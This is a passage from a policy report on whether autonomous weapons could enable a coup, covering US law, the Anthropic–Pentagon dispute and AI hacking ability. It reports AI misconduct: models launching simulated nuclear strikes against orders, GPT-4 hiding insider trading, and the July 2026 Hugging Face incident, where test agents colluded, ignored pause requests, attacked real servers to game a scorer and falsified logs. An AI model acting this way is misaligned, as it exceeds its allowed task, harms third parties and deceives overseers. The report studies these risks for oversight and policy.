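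Automation would remove more people lower down the chain of command. Suppose a president wants to use 100 armed drones. Orders might pass through the defence secretary, a four-star commander, a task force commander and a unit commander before they reach the crews. If each drone is remotely operated by its own pilot, 100 people at the bottom can refuse. If each operator controls ten drones, ten people can. If the unit commander activates all 100 as autonomous weapons, nobody below that commander has to decide to fire, and only four people apart from the president have to agree.

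Technicians would still have to charge and arm the drones, and the Lyptsi figures suggest that they and other staff could number more than 200. But they can only refuse if they know what the mission is. A pilot can see the parliament on his screen, but a technician who believes he is preparing drones for a patrol has no reason to object.

Software could reduce the number further. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) summarises a review of ten AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In one, Special Operations Command is building a system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together autonomously. In another, the Marine Corps is testing AI agents that help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. A common control system for drones could become a single point of failure, since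 whoever controlled it might direct machines from several manufacturers at once.

### A directive about accidents

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might meet this standard by choosing the time, area and type of target before launch, because the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

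Department of Defense policy requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Under the 2023 version of the policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries decide each time. The exemptions include weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack while a person supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

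Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon and that the update was "not a major policy change". The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the process. Outsiders have little idea how strict that process is. In late 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

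The directive's stated purpose, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes from the 2012 version, is to reduce failures that could cause "unintended engagements", such as attacks on the wrong target because of a software error or an enemy hacker. This aim is sensible but has little to do with a coup, because a president who sent autonomous drones to keep lawmakers out of the Capitol would be using them intentionally. The directive requires the people who authorise and operate such weapons to follow the law, but it does not require the weapons to reject an illegal order.

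A president can also have the directive rewritten. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, asking how he would protect testing and human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have moved towards writing limits into law, which a president could not change by memorandum. Suppliers can also seek limits by contract, as the AI company Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon.

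Some critics want the new version to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon if its actions can lead to a kill. That would help with the common control systems now in development, because the individual drones they direct need not be especially autonomous. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group ARI, doubts that human supervision works even where the rules require it, because supervisors come to trust the machine and have too little time to think, so they approve whatever it proposes. Supervisors who did this would not hinder a coup.

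### Machines on American streets

US law treats soldiers at home differently from soldiers abroad. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The Act does not apply to the National Guard, the states' part-time military forces, when it serves under a governor.

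The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 was not written with robots in mind, but it applies to anyone who "uses" part of the military to enforce the law. A general who sends an Army drone unit to arrest demonstrators could therefore arguably break it even if no soldier leaves the base. Drone crews are also soldiers, even when they operate the drones remotely.

The argument gets weaker as weapons lose their human crews. In 1975, in a case arising from the armed standoff at Wounded Knee, a federal court in South Dakota held that the Posse Comitatus Act prohibits the direct use of troops but not the use of military equipment. A related law requires the defence secretary to prevent direct participation in searches, seizures and arrests by "a member" of the armed forces. A government lawyer could cite the ruling, and the fact that a machine is not a member, to argue that a fully autonomous robot is only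 equipment. No court has had to decide this, and a judge might well find that an armed robot under military orders does what Congress wanted to stop soldiers doing.

Loans are a bigger gap, because Title 10 lets the defence secretary make military equipment available to civilian police. Today, a police force that borrows an armoured vehicle still needs officers to drive it and make the arrests. Borrowing autonomous machines that could guard a building and clear a street would be closer to borrowing troops. The Posse Comitatus Act was meant to keep soldiers out of policing, but it offers little protection when equipment can do soldiers' work under the orders of civilian officials.

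The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating back to 1792. It lets the president use the armed forces at home if a state asks for help against an insurrection, if he considers that unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or, in some cases, if violence deprives people of their constitutional rights. He must first order the insurgents to disperse within a limited time. He does not need Congress's approval, and the law sets no deadline for withdrawing the troops. One provision lets him use the militia, the armed forces or "any other means", which would easily cover robots.

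The Insurrection Act does not let a president close Congress or cancel an election. If he used it as a pretext to do either, his orders would be illegal whether soldiers or machines carried them out. The practical difference is that soldiers could notice in time. They are taught not to obey a plainly illegal order, and their commanders can consult lawyers, as the South Korean officers did when told to seize election servers. Courts usually act later. Marines and National Guard soldiers arrived in Los Angeles in June 2025, but it was September before Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the Trump administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using them for crowd control and traffic blockades, and the government appealed.

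The 2027 budget request includes $605 million for National Guard deployments in Washington and $216 million for a Guard force that responds to domestic incidents. The president commands the Washington Guard without a governor's consent, and the Justice Department has long held that the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind that Guard in its militia role. The Department of War slides do not connect these missions with autonomous weapons. But if the Guard did receive such weapons, the president would face fewer legal obstacles to using them in Washington than anywhere else in the country.

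### One command or several

Supporters of AutoWarCom have good reasons to want a single headquarters. If the Army, Navy and Air Force each develop drones separately, they may pay three times for the same work and end up with machines that cannot communicate with each other. The Cipher Brief notes that Congress has created specialised commands before, when separate efforts led to duplication or left dangerous gaps. Ryan thinks a single command could make better use of the data that drone missions produce and help engineers learn from the people who use their machines. Ukraine and Russia have both set up drone branches for the same military reasons.

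One headquarters could also make control safer. It could keep a record of every order, give Congress one commander to question and require every supplier to meet the same security standards. A hidden flaw in a drone may be easier to miss when five organisations buy drones under different rules.

The command's headquarters could gain too much control, because it might choose the supplier, specify whose orders the software accepts, train the crews and influence their promotions. Several organisations now share those jobs, and each can object to what another is doing. Special Operations Command has combined many of them for decades without becoming a threat to the government, but it relies on tens of thousands of people who can refuse orders. A force that depended on common software might follow whoever controlled the software.

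In spring 2026, months before Hegseth announced AutoWarCom, Jeffrey Ladish commented on the drone budget. Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, and previously worked on security at Anthropic. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that he said autonomous systems could change the dynamics of military confrontations and make events such as coups easier to carry out and more common. He gave no estimate of how likely this was, and the article does not explain how he thought it would happen. His remark fits the argument that Davidson and colleagues make about machines with one master, but it is expert opinion, not further evidence. In the same article, Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that every advanced AI system the institute had tested by December had exploitable gaps in its safeguards, which is a reason to worry about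 misuse by hackers as well as by presidents.

The announcement of the command is not evidence that anyone intends to misuse it. Hegseth's stated reasons for it are the cost of weapons and the speed of change in Ukraine, and his plan would move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, which could spread control more widely. How easily the command could be misused depends largely on details he has not published, such as whether each service keeps its own control system or shares one with the others, and whether the people who update the software also command the drones. The Pentagon could require two commanders to approve any armed use of the drones within the United States, much as nuclear rules divide authority between people.

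Congress could settle some of this when it considers the authorities that West and Strasiser want. It could grant them only if software and operations are controlled separately, or close the gap in the Posse Comitatus Act by naming autonomous machines. If Hegseth delegates his existing powers instead, the command could start work in October 2027, before lawmakers have voted on either measure.

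## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides which orders an AI refuses

Congress and the Pentagon can limit what a military machine will do, and so can the company that supplies its AI. The company can write limits into its contract or train the AI to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has done both. In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government work after the company insisted on keeping two contract terms.

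Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier could prohibit lawful uses of its AI. Either side's preferred contract would have forbidden using Claude in a coup, because that would be unlawful. But that ban protects people only if someone can judge whether an order is lawful before the machine carries it out.

### The two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy let officials analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause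 allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to run them and doubted that such weapons would show the judgement that professional troops show every day. A month earlier, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had warned that a handful of people might one day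 run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked their company that week for similar limits on the military use of its AI.

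At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later accepted in court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

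OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The weapons clause it published applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may prohibit little. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so Hegseth could not loosen it by rewriting the directive. It also planned to run its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

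### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model after delivery, and cannot see what officials ask it.

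The government then argued that the company might poison a future version instead. Lin did not believe officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

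In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes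 that the majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive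 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The two rulings concern different kinds of limit. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Such a policy can restrain a department that intends to honour it, but it would not stop an official during a self-coup. Training might, because the model would still refuse wherever it was deployed. Katsas treated that kind of training as grounds for removing a supplier.

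On his reading, a company that trained a drone to refuse to blockade a legislature would also have "manipulated" the drone. The Pentagon would still have to find that this posed a risk to national security. An honest defence secretary would not find that, but a dishonest one could use the power to replace the supplier months before he needed the drones.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with the fact that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If one supplier can rule out a lawful mission, others can too, and a company whose executives opposed a war could refuse to support it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful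 military uses of its technology.

Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A Pentagon spokesman had said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. On this view, Anthropic's limits made planning harder without preventing anything the department wanted to do.

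The government could also cite Davidson and colleagues' warning about secret loyalties. A company that could switch off an army's machines for good reasons could also switch them off for bad ones, and it would be a single point of failure.

Anthropic argues that no company has to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, and that the manufacturer often knows best how the product fails. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Restrictions in a contract differ from a supplier's interference discovered in battle, because the customer can read and reject them before signing. The company could add that the law changes slowly. If Congress never imagined that AI could search everyone's records at once, a "lawful" use may be one that voters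 would have forbidden.

Anthropic weakened this case at a meeting in December 2025 when, according to Michael, its leaders suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A commander in the middle of an attack could reasonably refuse to work that way.

The government has the better argument about ordinary military operations, because someone accountable to voters ought to decide. Its argument is much weaker when the president himself may be breaking the law, because under "all lawful uses" officials he appoints decide what is lawful. But Anthropic would be a poor judge of that too, since it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov and is not accountable to voters. Armies already have a rule that gives this judgement to the person who receives the order.

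### When a soldier must refuse

American military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets out the rules for military trials, tells soldiers to presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys does so at his own risk. The presumption does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an illegal order can plead that he was following orders, unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

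The courts have applied the duty mainly to atrocities. Lieutenant William Calley said he was obeying orders when he killed civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and an American military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973. In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of villagers coming home from work during a curfew. An Israeli court later wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it. International law also requires soldiers to refuse such orders.

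An order to guard a parliament is not manifestly unlawful, because troops routinely guard parliaments legally and a private at the gate can't know whether the president's emergency is genuine. The officers who stalled in Seoul mostly did so by asking for reasons or moving slowly, which did not require them to decide whether the order was manifestly unlawful.

Even reminding troops that they must refuse illegal orders can cause a political fight. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies did so in a video, without saying which orders they had in mind. Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". In January 2026 Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, and moved to reduce his rank as a retired navy captain. The following month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and Judge Richard Leon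 blocked the action against Kelly on free speech grounds.

The lawmakers had described the law correctly, but their critics also had a point. A warning that names no order may lead soldiers to doubt lawful ones, and a soldier who guessed wrong would face a court martial. Software can't be court-martialled, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it from disobeying orders or taking part in a crime, so its designers have to decide how it should treat a doubtful order.

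### One order, three designs

Suppose a president declares an emergency and says armed agents are about to attack the legislature. The opposition says he has invented the threat. Lawmakers plan to vote in two hours on ending the emergency. The president orders military robots to surround the building and let nobody in.

In the simplest design, the AI obeys its commander and leaves questions of law to people. In another, it refuses clearly illegal orders, as a soldier should. In a third, it refers doubtful orders to an authority outside the chain of command and waits for an answer.

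The refusing design is closest to a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want designers to make AI agents refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They call an agent that obeys regardless of the law an "AI henchman", and are particularly worried about governments using them, because human officials, unlike AI henchmen, can refuse illegal orders and fear prosecution for obeying them. They think the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of a person. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, instead of considering only what its user intended. The paper leaves open exactly which laws agents should follow and how agents should act when the law is unclear.

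| Situation | Obeys its commander | Refuses clearly illegal orders | Refers doubtful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order to surround the building | Carries it out | Probably carries it out | Waits for an answer |
| A later order to drag lawmakers out | Carries it out | Probably refuses | Refuses or waits |
| False evidence of an attack | Makes no difference | Could persuade it to obey | Fails if the second authority can check it |
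| A real attack | Protects the building | Protects the building, unless it misjudges the law | May protect the building too late |
| Whom the president needs | The commander | The commander, and possibly whoever can retrain or deceive the machine | The commander and the second authority |

Robots designed to refuse illegal orders could easily fail to refuse the most important one. A president who understood how they worked would avoid giving a blatantly illegal order. He could order one group to guard the legislature's gates, another to close a road and a third to check identity papers, and each order would look lawful on its own. Lawmakers might already be shut out of the building by the time he gave an order that the robots identified as illegal.

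The president could also lie. A colonel who hears that terrorists are inside the parliament can check by phoning a friend in the building or turning on the television, but a machine may have only the information that its commander's network supplies. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal therefore needs a machine with both knowledge of the law and sources of information that the president does not control.

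Orders whose legality is contested are harder still, because even honest judges may need months to settle the question. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, but a machine guarding the legislature's gate would have had minutes to decide whom to let in. Designers could avoid the need for a machine to judge the emergency by programming it never to keep legislators out of the chamber. A machine can apply that rule more reliably than an instruction to obey the constitution, and the rule would protect the legislature's vote whether or not the threat was real.

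Such a rule needs exceptions, because a building might really contain a bomb, but a plotter would claim that it did even if it didn't. Requiring a second person's approval could help. If only the Speaker could approve closing the building to members, a president would need the cooperation of the person he was trying to shut out. An official he could dismiss would not provide this protection. The robots would also need a default in case the Speaker did not answer in time. Waiting outside would be safer for the vote but worse in a real attack. Armies that want two people to authorise the use of force must also decide what happens if one of them does not answer.

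### The cost of refusing in war

A machine that wrongly refuses an order could get soldiers killed. An air defence system that refused on legal grounds to shoot at an incoming missile would be worse than useless, and an enemy who learned what made it hold fire could create those conditions on the battlefield.

If illegal orders were rare, most of the orders a machine refused would be lawful, even if the machine were very accurate. Suppose one order in 100,000 is clearly illegal, and the machine refuses 95 per cent of illegal orders and mistakenly refuses 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse on average 0.95 illegal ones and about 100 lawful ones. Only about one refusal in 106 would be justified, and commanders would soon demand a way to switch off the machine's ability to refuse.

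Now suppose that the machine checks only orders to act against a legislature, court or election office in its own country. If one in 1,000 of those orders is illegal and the error rates stay the same, the machine would refuse, on average, 0.95 illegal orders and about one lawful order in every 1,000, so nearly half its refusals would be right. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a narrow rule against helping to seize power is easier to defend in wartime than a general power to judge orders. The narrow rule would also not affect machines at the front.

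What a machine does after refusing an order matters as much as how often it refuses. A robot that is wrong to refuse could do far more damage by acting against its commander than by stopping and reporting its refusal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 language models tested launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises without real weapons, and the models are now old, but they show that an AI that disobeys will not necessarily act with restraint.

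### What developers promise

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave. The document notes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the person gained it by a fair process, remains accountable through courts and elections, and is acting openly.

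Among other things, Anthropic absolutely prohibits Claude from assisting an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. Anthropic intends its absolute prohibitions to apply only in flagrant cases, so this one is about as narrow as a soldier's duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. It leaves less obvious cases, including most orders to surround a building, to Claude's judgement. Claude is supposed to object by declining to take part, not by deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for.

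OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, says less about coups. It commits OpenAI to not letting people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, which seems to cover keeping lawmakers from a vote. It also tells the models not to enforce the law themselves.

OpenAI says that its basic principles apply to all deployments of its models, while Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Anthropic's published rules therefore do not establish whether Claude Gov would refuse to help with a coup. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections.

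A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 as a simulated stock trader, told it that the firm disapproved of insider trading and then had a colleague pass it an illegal tip. Under pressure to make money, it usually traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. Current models are much more capable and their developers train them differently, so the result doesn't show how they would behave, but it is a reason to test them. A useful test would give a military model many versions of the order to surround the legislature, some with a real attack and some with a false one, and count how often it wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly obeys.

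Whoever runs that test would also have to check who can change the model afterwards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports removing much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have since added defences, but an army with full control of a model could retrain it without asking the supplier. A president who feared that the model would refuse his orders could then look for a few technicians willing to retrain it.

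## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: AI agents and the hacking of armed machines

A plotter without a president's authority over the technicians might have to hack a military AI instead. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues listed hacking as one of four routes to military force. At the time, no AI system had carried out a large break-in without human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

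### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the public internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

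One agent did much of the early organising and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Other agents persuaded those with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. But some agents disrupted each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

On 11 July an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Within 13 hours the agents had administrator-level control over several groups of servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran code on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories.

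The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93 per cent came from this group. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had the answers and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

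The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. The agents ran on only a few models and influenced one another, so there were fewer independent chances of refusal than there were agents. An army of machines running the same AI could have the same weakness.

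Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. After discovering the attack on Hugging Face, it shut down ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

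Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the agents' records. They found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of those records. These entries all appeared to be small tests, but the team could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents had been trying to fool the automatic scorer. A commander who relied on a military AI's own log of its actions could be misled in the same way.

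The incident shows that AI agents can conduct a large operation without human hackers. People built the models, supplied the computers and set the test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents had no political aim and attacked no military system. OpenAI could not keep its agents to their assigned task, whereas a coup plotter would need agents that attacked a chosen target at the right time and stopped when told to.

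In later experiments, OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. This is reassuring about use by ordinary customers, but someone inside an AI company might be able to run a model without that software and those instructions.

### What controlled tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks, where it knows which defences are present. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside a small company network and must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

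In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's network-attack test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say how it would perform against good defences.

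A newer version of Mythos did better the following month. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes computers of the kind that control industrial machinery, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Those computers resemble a weapon's controls more than an office network does, although this network was also undefended.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI added protective software and stronger access controls, and did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

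| Simulation | Reported | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
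| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for the Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even 12 successes out of 12 leave some doubt about reliability, which would matter to a plotter with only one chance. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

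Zero Energy was also easier than it should have been. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. The network had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud services and no ordinary users, and one of Windows' main protections was off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but thought the network might be more secure than many real ones.

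The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took about 15 hours. That cost would not stop many plotters, but the time needed might. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about twice as long as the South Korean Assembly needed to vote down martial law. Someone hacking an army would probably have to break in beforehand and stay hidden until the night of the coup, which Zero Energy did not test.

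### Two uses in a coup

A hacker could help a coup by taking over armed machines, or by disabling or misleading the forces that might oppose it. Taking over a machine is usually harder, because the attacker has to understand its controls, send it orders that it accepts and keep its owners from regaining control. If he wanted a hundred hijacked drones to surround a parliament, he would also need them charged, armed and within range, and he would not control the crews who normally do that work.

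Disabling a machine is easier than taking control of it, and could be enough for a coup, because a drone that won't start cannot defend the government. A plotter who already commanded one loyal unit might only need to keep the other units' machines in their hangars for a few hours. The attack would keep those units out of the fight, as the army's hesitation did for the ten men in Ghana. But if it failed in some units, their officers would know something was wrong and might start looking for the culprit.

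Misleading people could be easier still. False orders or reports could persuade officers that a coup had already won, or send loyal troops to the wrong side of the city. The effects of cutting communications would be less certain. Officers who heard nothing might stay put, as Singh's theory suggests, but the plotters would also lose a way to announce their victory. In Seoul, a telephone failure might have kept lawmakers from learning what was happening, or stopped Yoon from pressing General Kwak to act.

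On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of Venezuela. The raid shows that cyber-attacks can help to seize a leader, though such an operation can also require much else. General Dan Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to clear a path for the force. Trump credited American expertise for a blackout in the city, but did not explain how much of the blackout was due to hacking.

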